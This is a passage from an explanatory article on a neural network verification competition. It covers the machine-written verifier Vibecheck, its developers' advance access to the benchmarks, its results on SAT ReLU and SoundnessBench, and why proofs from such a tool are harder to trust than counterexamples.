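A general chair's tool came second, which makes the automated procedure more important. Vibecheck's developers also knew most of the problems in advance. Fifteen of the main-track benchmarks have a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names, and their networks were public while Vibecheck was being built. αβ-CROWN's team had the same advantage for longer. One aim Ladner and colleagues list for future editions is to reduce the tuning of tools to the benchmarks.

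People didn't write Vibecheck by hand, so its soundness is a natural worry, but the competition results offer some reassurance. The organizers marked none of its answers as incorrect, although thirteen tools were looking for counterexamples. On SAT ReLU, Vibecheck got all 100 known verdicts right. On SoundnessBench, it proved 14 cases, found 39 violations and left seven open. PyRAT, CORA and αβ-CROWN also proved 14.

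This evidence is much better for the 1,161 violations, which anyone can check, than for the 1,947 proofs. A proof passes as long as no other tool refutes it, and the strongest tools use similar bounds, so they could share a mistake. Handwritten verifiers have bugs too. For example, αβ-CROWN gave a wrong answer on its own team's benchmark. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal of requiring every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. A small, carefully verified checker could then confirm each "holds" result, regardless of who or what wrote the verifier.
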